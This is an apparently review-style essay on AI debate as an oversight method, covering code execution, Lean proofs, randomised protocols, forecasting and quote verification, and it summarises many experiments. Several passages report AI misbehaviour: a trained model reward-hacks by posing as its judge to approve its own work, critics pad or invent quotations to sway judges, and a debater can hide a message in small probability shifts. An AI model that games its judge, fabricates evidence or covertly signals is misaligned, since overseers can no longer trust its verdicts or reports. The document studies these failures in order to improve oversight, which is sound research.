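A failing test refutes a program only if the problem permits the input and the expected output is right. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes an AI agent that searches for inputs that break contest programs. Before testing any program, the agent improves its own tools. It gives its validator, which decides whether an input is permitted, some inputs that break the rules and some unusual ones that obey them, and repairs the validator if it misjudges either kind. It also refines its checker, which decides whether an output is right.

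Published tests need this kind of scrutiny too. Elasky and colleagues had AI models review BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 Python tasks, and the models found at least one problem in 646 of them. One task is to produce a series of dates that includes both the first and the last day. From 1 to 10 January there are ten such dates, but a program must produce nine to pass the test. In a debate on this task, both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge approved them, but both programs failed the test. Another test can be passed only if three files in one folder have the same name, which no file system allows.

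Faults like these let a critic win easily by truthfully saying that a correct program will fail the tests. They also make the answer key unreliable. In an earlier experiment on the unrepaired tasks, judges appeared to approve 90 per cent of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30 per cent when they saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues attribute this difference to the tasks and tests rather than debate itself.

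*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes rules that let critics challenge the question as well as the answer. Every criticism must come with a witness, something a verifier can use to check the claim within a fixed budget. For a wrong answer, the witness might be a counterexample or a failing test. For a badly posed question, it might be two incompatible readings that lead to different answers. A computer can run the failing test, but someone still has to decide whether both readings are reasonable.

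### Debates over code that nobody ran

The tree program comes from an experiment on whether debate helps a weaker model assess a stronger model's work. The stronger model writes a solution as proposer, then reads it as critic and says whether it agrees. Proposer and critic then make two rounds of speeches, and the weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Because the critic is free to agree, both debaters can win or lose together. The experiment compares debate with open consultancy, in which the consultant defends its own solution instead of an assigned one.

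Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In an ARC puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, and every cell must be right. They determined correctness using hidden tests for the programs and hidden grids for the puzzles.

Nobody ran code during the debates. The critic and the judge traced programs by writing out what they believed each line would do. In the tree debate, the critic traced five inputs, found no fault and agreed with the proposer. The judge then tried n = 3 and s = 3, worked out that the program would print a tree with a total of 5, and correctly rejected the program. According to the paper's commentary, the critic raised the 2n − 1 bound, but in the full transcript the critic defends the program. The critic worked out the bound while drafting a speech but kept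 to its position because its instructions were not to change sides. The proposer's next speech responds to some of that drafting, so it seems to have leaked into the debate and may have given the judge a hint.

The judge missed the second fault. When the same model judged the program without a debate, it listed the numbering of parents as verified. Running the program with three nodes and a target of 6 would have exposed the mistake.

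Elasky and colleagues scored the judges using macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often that verdict was right with the proportion of answers deserving it that received it. If three-quarters of the answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 75 per cent of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

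| Debater / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, debate minus consultancy (95% interval) | p-value | False approvals, as a share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +0.140 (0.105 to 0.178) | < 0.001 | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | +0.140 (0.061 to 0.227) | < 0.001 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | ARC | +0.157 (0.062 to 0.258) | 0.003 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
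| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.014 (−0.009 to 0.037) | 0.234 | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.002 (−0.034 to 0.031) | 0.930 | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairings here, whereas Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found weak effects or none in 2024 when judges could see the whole problem. In those three pairings, false approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections changed by less than 3. Reducing false approvals is more useful if the verdicts are used as training rewards, because a false approval rewards the model for a wrong answer.

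The rebuttals added almost nothing. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening assessment, its verdicts matched those from full debates on 94 to 99 per cent of questions for the three pairings that benefited. This is weak evidence against the longer debates that the theory relies on, because the debaters were untrained and their speeches didn't narrow the dispute round by round.

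The size of the benefit also depended on how good the judge was alone. With the first Qwen pairing, Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge with the 122B model and removed instructions that told it to be sceptical of the proposer. The gain shrank from 14 points to 2, which was no longer statistically significant, because the consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.82 while debate scores barely changed. So the critic mostly supplied an ability that the original judge lacked. A second consultant did not supply this ability, since adding one to the original pairing produced no significant improvement.

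### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues use two conditions to explain why two of the five pairings did not benefit. The first is that a model must be better at checking solutions than at writing them. This was true in all five pairings, so it was not enough on its own. The second is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. In the two pairings that did not benefit, critic and judge were about equally good at this.

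The judge also has to treat a criticism as a claim to check. To measure this, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had verified anything itself. Among correct verdicts, the judges in the three successful pairings had done so in 78 to 100 per cent of cases. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Instead of checking, it tended to summarise what the debaters had said. No human checked Claude's labels, though labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

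One gpt-oss debate concerned a program that should print 1 when its input is 0. The critic correctly said that the program would fail on this input, although it predicted an output of 0 when the actual output was 4. The judge replied with a table showing that the program handled 0 as a special case and printed 1. The program contains no such special case, but the judge approved the program with 99 per cent confidence.

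The experiment had only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so it can't show how much each one matters. Running the code could make the second condition much less demanding. If the rules had required someone to run the program on 0, it would have output 4, and a judge inclined to summarise would have had the right fact to repeat.

Running the code would also protect correct programs from false criticism. In a debate about a correct program called "The Tournament", the critic skipped a line that updates a counter while tracing the code and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. In another debate, both debaters rightly agreed that a program was correct, but the judge invented a bug that the preceding line prevents. The judge then produced two different traces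 of the same example, and neither matched the program's real output.

Critics wrongly rejected correct answers in 3 to 11 per cent of the code debates and in less than 2 per cent of the ARC debates. Elasky and colleagues think this is because it is easier to make a false claim about code look plausible. A false trace of a program looks much like a true one until somebody runs the program, whereas an invented rule for an ARC grid puzzle has to fit several worked examples.

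### Training debaters without tools

Those models had no training in debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to debate and measured the effect on its judge. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge scores a model's work, and training makes high scores more likely. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

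The task was competition mathematics. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and the judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob received the rest. A single model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. Alice started slightly below the judge's level on these problems and soon overtook it. The experimenters used the answer key only to measure results, except in one comparison run that trained Alice on it directly.

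When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob and approved her own work. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training. When Bob took part, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak.

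| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate's peak is really higher, but say this is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They think it matters more that accuracy did not collapse, because outside an experiment there is no answer key to show when to stop training.

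The judge's instructions state that nobody has access to tools, including code execution, search and a calculator. One published example contains a mistake that running code could have caught. During the day, a boss puts nine letters, numbered in order, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, letter 8 has already been typed. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice, training without Bob, answered 128, which is only the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are still waiting. The judge called her reasoning sound.

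Alice wrongly assumed that letter 9 is always the first one typed after lunch. The secretary may have finished it already, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can come at any of k + 1 points in the order or be missing from it, which gives k + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. A short program that listed every sequence of deliveries and typing would have printed the same number, however confidently Alice argued.

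The critic, Bob, also exploited the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default, unless the designers restrict the players.

They also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason privately before voting and had to respond in fewer than fifty words. Bob bluffed and routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution. Giving Alice a rebuttal almost restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations. So a rebuttal can help when the judge is weak, even though rebuttals made no difference in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues.

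In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train Bob alone, and he learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Recognizing correct solutions was evidently easier than convincing this judge. A failing test or a calculation would spare an honest debater much of the work of persuasion.

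### Letting a run decide

There seems to be no published experiment in which debaters argue before a judge and any of them can run code. The closest experiments lack either an opponent or a judge.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested AI judges with and without a code interpreter, but without debate. The judges compared 310 pairs of programs for difficult contest problems. One program in each pair was correct, and the other was a failed attempt by GPT-4. A judge built on GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the correct program 31 per cent of the time without the interpreter and 71 per cent with it. A stronger judge with a more elaborate prompt improved from 38 to 72 per cent. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so without the interpreter the judges systematically preferred the wrong program, perhaps because they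 favoured the style of code that models like themselves write.

The tools did not help everywhere. On simple programming tasks, where judges already scored above 97 per cent, they lowered agreement with the correct answer by up to 9 points. On difficult arithmetic word problems, the judges with tools reached only about 56 per cent, and one judge did better without them. These were GPT-4-era models, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. But the design has a weakness that would remain with better models. Running the code provides an external check, but a model chooses which tests to write and interprets the results, and the final judge receives only its conclusion.

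In *RLAC* (2025), one model writes a program and a critic proposes a single test that it expects the program to fail. Software runs the test. The critic gets the reward if the program fails, and the programmer gets it if the program passes. Neither can gain by being persuasive, because no judge decides the result. RLAC is the closest existing design to a debate settled by running code, although the programmer and critic exchange no arguments.

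The method relies on a simple identity. Let R(a, c) be 1 if program a passes test c, and 0 if it fails. Then a passes every test exactly when

min over c of R(a, c) = 1

The critic looks for the test that gives the minimum, so that training doesn't have to run them all. Training with this method took 192,000 test runs, compared with 7.86 million for a method that used the full set of tests. The gains in accuracy were small. The trained model averaged 53.2 per cent across several programming benchmarks, compared with 52.3 for the full-test method and 50.8 before training. When training started from a different version of the model, the figures were 56.6, 55.9 and 55.1.

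The critic has to keep learning. When the experimenters froze it, the share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42 to 34 per cent over three rounds, because the programmer learned to avoid the faults the critic looked for. The software that ran the tests also had to be reliable. In a parallel experiment on writing biographies, replacing the fact-checker's verdicts with random ones left the model slightly less accurate than it had been before training. Even in the programming experiment, the reward depended partly on another model's work, because the expected outputs came from a simulated solution, and some of them were wrong.

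### Formal proofs

The two-line argument given earlier proves that subtree sizes add up to at least 2n − 1 in every tree, which no number of tests could do. The proof checker Lean can confirm the argument once someone writes the claim and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small program at Lean's core checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the theorems already proved. If every step passes, the claim holds for every value of n.

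Checking a formal proof in Lean is the strictest external check available to a debate. The judge doesn't have to follow the proof, and its length hardly matters. Lean also defeats obfuscated arguments, because it rejects a proof with an invalid step even if neither debater could have found that step. A valid proof establishes a claim, which passing tests cannot do, but a failed attempt at a proof does not refute the claim as a failed test would. Alice may have been unable to find a proof, or to write it out in full.

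Checking a proof is also much stricter than checking a final answer. In a trial mathematics debate by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer asserted without proof that a certain sequence gave the largest possible ratio. The critic accepted this, and the final number was correct. That solution would pass a check against an answer key, but Lean would not accept it until somebody proved the missing step.

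Debaters can still dispute whether the formal statement matches the question. Suppose Alice offers a Lean proof that whenever her tree program prints a tree, the subtree sizes add up to s. The proof could be valid even if her program is useless, because a program that prints "No" for every input never prints a tree and so satisfies the same statement.

An AI-generated proof from January 2026 raised this problem in earnest. GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from OpenAI, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs, solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had helped to pose in the 1970s. It concerns factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The question is whether there are infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n for which

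a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!

where a and b are each at least some fixed fraction ε of n, and a + b exceeds n by more than a fixed multiple of log n.

Read literally, the question is trivial. If a = n, then a + b − n = b, so the two products are identical and one divides the other. Any large enough b will do. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, but nobody would learn anything about what Erdős had in mind. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Nat Sothanaphan, 2026) describes the result that the AI systems proved, which also requires a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n. This bound rules out the trivial solution and makes the theorem substantive.

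Lean can certify both versions, but it can't determine which one Erdős meant. If Alice had submitted the trivial version in a debate, Bob could have exposed it by pointing to a = n, and the judge would then have had to decide whether the question was meant to allow that kind of answer. That is much easier to decide than whether a long proof is correct, and a person can usually do it by looking at a few examples, but it still requires a judgement about meaning. The checker must also be outside the debaters' control, because a debater who could alter the tests, add an axiom or edit the formal statement after the debate began could win without being right.

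## Experiments and measurements with uncertain results

An experiment can give different results when repeated, whereas a program normally gives the same output each time it runs on the same input. Suppose Alice says a new glue holds in 75 per cent of joints and Bob says 50 per cent. If they test one joint and it holds, that result is only one and a half times as likely under Alice's figure as under Bob's. They would need to test about fifty joints to tell the two figures apart with an error rate of around 3 per cent, and halving the gap between the figures would roughly quadruple the number of tests needed. Every test takes time and materials, and some events, such as a particular election, cannot be repeated.

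Kovařík and Carey allow for uncertain results in their model of debate, where an experiment is an easier and possibly less reliable way of learning about the world. If the question is which restaurant someone should visit, the truth is how satisfied that person would be after eating there, and the experiment might be comparing the menus.

### Why halving fails for random processes

Halving exposes a lie about a deterministic simulation because at least one half must contain an error. Irving and colleagues point out that this stops working if each step involves chance, because Alice can choose the noise so that every step is plausible but the final result is almost impossible.

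For example, suppose the question is how many heads to expect in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and Alice offers a sample run with 100 heads. She says that there were 50 heads after 50 tosses. Whichever half Bob challenges, repeated halving leads to a single toss that Alice says came up heads. The judge can't object to that, although the chance of 100 heads in a row is about 1 in 10³⁰.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered several repairs but left the problem open. The designers could make the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, part of the question, so that each step has only one right answer. But they doubted that real AI systems could learn to play this game, especially if the simulated process is chaotic, and a laboratory experiment has no seed to fix. Bob could instead point to a quantity that behaves implausibly, such as a share of heads that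 never drifts back towards one half. That would work for the coin, but they didn't believe such a quantity always exists. Bob could also produce a second plausible run that leads to a different answer, but a dishonest Bob could do this to discredit a typical run.

Claims about averages are awkward to debate even when the data are fixed. Debaters need about twenty rounds of halving to narrow a dispute over the mean of a million readings to one reading. They have to know the mean of every subset they mention, and the judge has to understand which readings each subset contains.

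### A random draw that neither debater controls

The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues includes a protocol for oracles with random answers. It concerns a procedure with T steps that ends in "yes" or "no". Alice claims that the procedure would end in "yes" at least two-thirds of the time, and Bob says that it would do so less than one-third of the time. The debaters go through the procedure one step at a time:

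1. Alice states the probability that this step gives "yes", given the earlier results it depends on.
2. Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, they record "yes" for this step. Otherwise they record "no".
4. Bob may stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability.

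If Bob stops the debate, the judge repeats the disputed step many times and compares the share of "yes" results with Alice's figure. Bob wins if the two differ by at least a fixed tolerance; otherwise Alice wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last recorded answer is the verdict.

The second step prevents Alice from choosing the noise. If the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, they add to 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.33. If one of the numbers is truly random and independent of the other, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Separate copies of the debaters supply the numbers, so neither side can adjust its number after seeing the other's. In the coin example, Alice must give a probability of 0.5 for each toss and accept whatever the draw produces. If she says 0.9, Bob stops the debate and the judge tosses the coin.

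The debaters therefore draw every result in the recorded run from Alice's stated probabilities, and nobody performs a real experiment unless Bob objects. As with the hidden photograph, the possibility of a check is supposed to keep Alice honest.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins at least 60 per cent of the time if her claim is true, and that an honest Bob limits her to at most 40 per cent if it is false. These margins are narrow partly because the procedure can give the wrong answer up to a third of the time. Taking a majority vote over about 130 debates widens them, giving the right answer about 99 per cent of the time.

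### How far small errors can spread

Bob can catch Alice only if her probability is wrong by more than the tolerance. Smaller errors escape, and in a procedure with T steps, errors of about 1/T at each step can add up to a large change in the final result. The theorem therefore needs a limit on how far small errors can change the conclusion, called a Lipschitz condition. Suppose someone alters the probabilities of the oracle's answers, each by at most δ. The procedure is K-Lipschitz if

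change in the probability that the procedure ends in "yes" ≤ K × δ

for every such alteration. The value of K depends on how the procedure combines its evidence. Consider three ways of using 101 separate tests:

| Rule for ending in "yes" | True chance that each test passes | K |
|---|---|---|
| One test, picked at random, passes | Any | 1 |
| Most of the tests pass | 75% | Just under 3 |
| All the tests pass | 100% | About 101 |

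Under the last rule, lowering each test's chance of passing from 100 to 99.9 per cent lowers the chance of a "yes" to about 90 per cent. The condition resembles the stability requirement of prover-estimator debate, except that it limits the effect of slightly wrong probabilities rather than wrong answers.

K can grow in proportion to T in the worst case. The number of oracle queries the judge must make grows as K², so the protocol saves the judge work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. For a procedure with 10,000 steps, K would have to be well below 100.

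### What one dispute costs

The published protocol sets a number d equal to 150K, rounded up. The tolerance is 1/(4d), and the number of times the judge repeats a disputed step is

r = 192 × d² × log 100

If K is 1, then d is 150, the tolerance is 1/600 (about 0.17 percentage points), and the judge needs 4,320,000 × log 100 samples. That is 19.9 million with natural logarithms, which fit the proof. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), a later analysis of the protocol, uses base-2 logarithms, which give 28.7 million. The number of samples rises quickly with K. With natural logarithms, it is about 180 million if K is 3 and about 200 billion if K is 100.

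These constants are far from the best possible. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the judge needs only a sixth as many samples, about 3.3 million, for the same reliability. Also setting d to 20 reduces this to about 59,000, and the same proof still gives the honest side at least a 55 per cent chance of winning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked their theorem in Lean, with somewhat different constants, and they advise readers to trust the Lean version if in doubt.

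Even the original figure of 20 million runs is manageable for a fast simulation. A computer that performs a thousand runs per second would finish in under six hours. But a laboratory that completed one trial every minute, day and night, would need 38 years, and even the looser version would take 41 days. Those times are for one dispute about one step, and training a debater would involve many disputes.

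The debaters face a similar difficulty. With the published constants, an honest Alice has to state each probability to within 1/1,200, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. In theory she can do this by querying the oracle at every step, even more often than the judge does. In training she would have to rely on her own predictions, and she probably could not predict the success rate of a new laboratory procedure that precisely without extensive data from that laboratory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough for the debaters.

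The paper's own example shows that the constants are far from practical. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and Alice combines the results of existing studies. She leaves one out, claiming a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob objects, so the judge asks human raters to assess the study and checks whether about three-quarters of them find such a flaw. At the published tolerance, this would take about 20 million ratings. The ratings would also measure opinion about the study, not caffeine's effect on students.

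More samples help only if their errors are independent. If a thermometer always reads one degree too high, 20 million readings will give a very precise average that is one degree too high. The theorem assumes that the oracle's answers have the right probabilities and are independent of each other, so it does not apply to a badly calibrated instrument.

Holland and colleagues show that the tolerance also lets Alice shift all her probabilities by up to 1/(16d), which is about 0.04 percentage points when K is 1, while hardly changing her chance of winning. She could use these shifts to convey something that the debate is not about. In a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, she could lean towards evidence that suggests neglected maintenance. Each shift reveals very little, but the total grows with the number of steps. With shifts this small, she would need something like millions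 of steps to convey much. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a consistent lean over many recent steps, as well as a single probability. With a window of 100 steps, he could catch a lean about a tenth as large, but the judge would have to sample more steps to check it.

### Events that happen only once

The judge can't rerun an election to settle a dispute about the probability of its result. Suppose Alice gives a candidate a 75 per cent chance of winning, Bob says 50 per cent, and Alice is right. If they receive a logarithmic score, based on the probability each gave to the actual result, Bob still has a 25 per cent chance of beating her, because he scores higher if the candidate loses.

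The designers could instead score debaters over many events. If Alice and Bob made the same pair of forecasts about fifty unrelated events, and Alice was right about the chances each time, she would finish with the better score about 97 per cent of the time. That could be enough for training, which depends on average rewards. Her total score would show that she is the better forecaster overall, but it wouldn't show who was right about this election.

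### Experiments too dangerous to run

Other experiments could be repeated but are too dangerous to run even once. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a dam would hold if the water rose well above the dam's limit. Raising the water would answer the question, but it might flood a town.

Kovařík and Carey mention dangerous experiments as a possible extension of their model. Such an experiment might bypass the debate and directly set both debaters' rewards and the error in the outcome, rather than just give the judge information. They don't analyse this case, but their definitions suggest two problems. First, the choice of experiment may depend on what the debaters have said, so a losing debater has a reason to steer the judge towards an experiment that could overturn the result. Second, the experiment's rewards don't have to add up to zero, so both debaters might benefit from the same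 disaster, and then neither would have a reason to warn the judge.

If the rules forbid the experiment, its result can no longer affect the debaters' rewards, just as a coin flip can't if nobody reveals it. The debaters could try to narrow the dispute to something safe to test, such as the strength of a concrete sample or the behaviour of a scale model. The judge could then check their claims against the test result, but would still have to decide what that result implies about the dam.

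Developers could also train the debaters on questions that safe experiments can settle, then use them on questions that would take a dangerous experiment to settle. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' scheme, the debate continues after training but nobody consults the oracle. People trust Alice's answer as long as Bob raises no objection. An objection about the dam would be a reason not to rely on her answer, and nobody would have to raise the water. This assumes that debaters who learned to be honest about testable claims stay honest when they know that no test will follow.

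### Forecasts that resolve too late

A forecast can be safe and easy to check but of little use in training because the answer comes too late. If Alice and Bob argue about the sea level in 2050, the developers can't wait until then to reward one of them. If the judge decides sooner, the debate has no external check.

The developers could train a model to predict how such questions will turn out and base the rewards on its predictions. But the debaters would then be trying to persuade that model, and its mistakes would go uncorrected until the real results arrived. The developers could also use shorter-term forecasts, such as next year's sea level, although a debater who does well on these may not do well on forecasts decades ahead.

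A third approach is to use questions that have already been resolved but whose answers the models don't know. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) did this with 202 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, using models whose training data ended before the questions were published. This avoids waiting for outcomes, but it only works for events that unfold in the short time between the end of a model's training data and the present. Debaters with a search engine might also find the answer online.

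### The closest trials

No published trial seems to have had opposing debaters argue before a judge and used a real experiment or a resolved forecast to determine who won. The case for using such checks in debate is therefore theoretical, and the nearest experiments test something different.

Schneider and Schramm studied cooperation in groups of three models. The models made separate forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and revised their own. No model had to defend a side, no judge chose a winner, and the models received no reward. The researchers measured the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is lower when a forecast gives a higher probability to what happened, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.693.

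| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

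Only the first change was statistically significant, and it would lose significance after a standard correction for four comparisons. The lack of improvement among copies matters for debate because developers usually plan to train a model against a copy of itself. But these copies had no reason to look for flaws in one another's forecasts, so the result is weak evidence of how opponents would behave.

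*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system, built on Gemini models, that generates scientific hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament. An AI model compares two hypotheses at a time through a simulated scientific debate, and each hypothesis earns an Elo rating from its wins and losses, as chess players do. Experts reviewed the system's suggestions for reusing existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, and in laboratory tests several of the suggested drugs killed leukaemia cells at clinically relevant concentrations.

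The laboratory results came after the tournament and did not decide any of the debates. They show that the system and the experts together found some promising drugs. To learn whether the debates themselves favoured true hypotheses, researchers would also have to test a sample of the hypotheses that lost. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, argues more broadly that such tournaments amount to one model grading another and so amplify the judge's biases. It describes laboratory confirmation like Co-Scientist's as rare.

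*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system that holds debates before and after its experiments. In the first debate, three AI agents help form testable hypotheses. In the second, another panel of three discusses the results. One agent looks for strong findings, another challenges their statistical significance, and the third checks whether the experiment is reproducible. This debate is about real results, but a further model decides which claims they support, so the verdict is still a model's opinion.

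Another test of Co-Scientist suggests how a real experiment could decide a debate without a long wait. A research group had discovered how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria but had not yet published the finding. The researchers gave Co-Scientist the question, and it proposed the same mechanism, in which the elements interact with the tails of different viruses that infect bacteria. Debaters could argue about unpublished results like this one, and the judge could look up the answer as soon as they finished. Few such questions would be available, and the researchers would have to keep the debaters from seeing their results.

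## Quoting documents and citing outside sources

Looking up a sentence takes much less work than repeating an experiment. Software can search a long document for a debater's quotation almost instantly, and it gets the same result every time. Debate researchers have tried this external check more often than any other. Their main experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used AI debaters such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but newer studies build on the methods.

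### How the quote tool works

Khan, Hughes and colleagues describe one such tool in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters can read a story that the judge can't see. A quotation reaches the judge in four steps:

1. The debater writes an argument and puts marks around any words it copies from the story.
2. Software removes the punctuation and capital letters from both the quotation and the story.
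3. The software searches the story for the quotation. If it finds the same words in the same order with nothing in between, it labels the quotation "verified". Otherwise it labels the quotation "unverified".
4. The judge reads the argument with the labels in place, under instructions to trust only verified quotes.

The debaters see the labels too, so one can point out when the other has misquoted the story. If a debater forgets the marks, the software doesn't check the words, and the judge should treat them as unverified.

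The matching is strict. In an earlier version, which Ansh Radhakrishnan describes in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a copying error gets the same label as an invented quotation. The wording of the instructions also matters. Models asked for a "quote" often copied something a character had said, and they copied nothing from articles without characters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore asked for a "passage" instead in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024).

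A "verified" label means that the words are in the document. If s is the quotation and D is the document, the software computes

V(s, D) = 1 if s appears in D, and 0 otherwise

This formula doesn't include the debater's claim, so the label can't show that the quotation supports it. Suppose a character who lies throughout a story says, "I never boarded the ship." A debater can quote this line as proof that he never boarded, and the software will correctly verify the quotation. The opponent then has to find the page where he boards.

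Khan and colleagues' matching rule could even verify a quote that means the opposite of the original. If a story says "No, refunds are available", the quote "No refunds are available" would still pass because it contains the same words.

### Debates about hidden stories

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) use only its questions about science-fiction stories that judges are unlikely to know. They give judges a choice between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so guessing scores about 50 per cent.

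The earliest results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a text to write one convincing argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make judges who had not read the full text more accurate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added a round of counter-arguments, and judges were still about as accurate without the arguments as with them.

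In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled humans, most of them from a university debating team. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn. The researchers kept only questions that earlier readers had said needed more than a sentence or two of context, so a single quotation was unlikely to settle the answer. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5 per cent, because some questions were ambiguous or were marked with the wrong answer.

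The consultants lost this comparison even though they gave judges more evidence. They revealed 402 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters together. Consultancies also lasted longer, so judges saw 5.8 per cent of the story on average, against 3.5 per cent in debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quoted heavily because judges had little reason to believe anything else they said. A debater's unquoted claim is more credible if an opponent who has read the story can't refute it.

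In 52 per cent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a key passage from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In a debate, an opponent would have had a strong reason to quote that passage. The amount of genuine text seems to matter less than whether an opponent can choose some of it.

Debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced humans as both debater and consultant. Judges were right in 78 per cent of AI debates and 80 per cent of AI consultancies, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 used the quote tool poorly. Its debaters together revealed only 127 new characters per round, and 35 per cent of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations. GPT-4 consultants defending the wrong answer deceived judges only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for human consultants.

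Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in 2024. They had GPT-4-Turbo write sixteen versions of each argument and kept the one that a model standing in for the judge rated most persuasive. Their human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions, and the model judge was another copy of GPT-4-Turbo.

| Study | Debaters or consultant | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
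| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not measured |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The model judge gained much more from a debate than from a consultant, which helped it little. It scored 92.5 per cent when it could read the story, so debate recovered about 60 per cent of the points the judge lost by not reading it.

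Judges also became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues call this weak evidence that debate between ideal players would favour the truth. Better quoting may explain some of the improvement with debaters, since the more persuasive ones used more and longer verified quotes and made up fewer quotes.

Both studies used models trained in ways that encourage honesty, which may have handicapped the side defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues added consultancy and the AI debaters partway through, with a changing group of participants, so their four conditions are not a clean randomised comparison.

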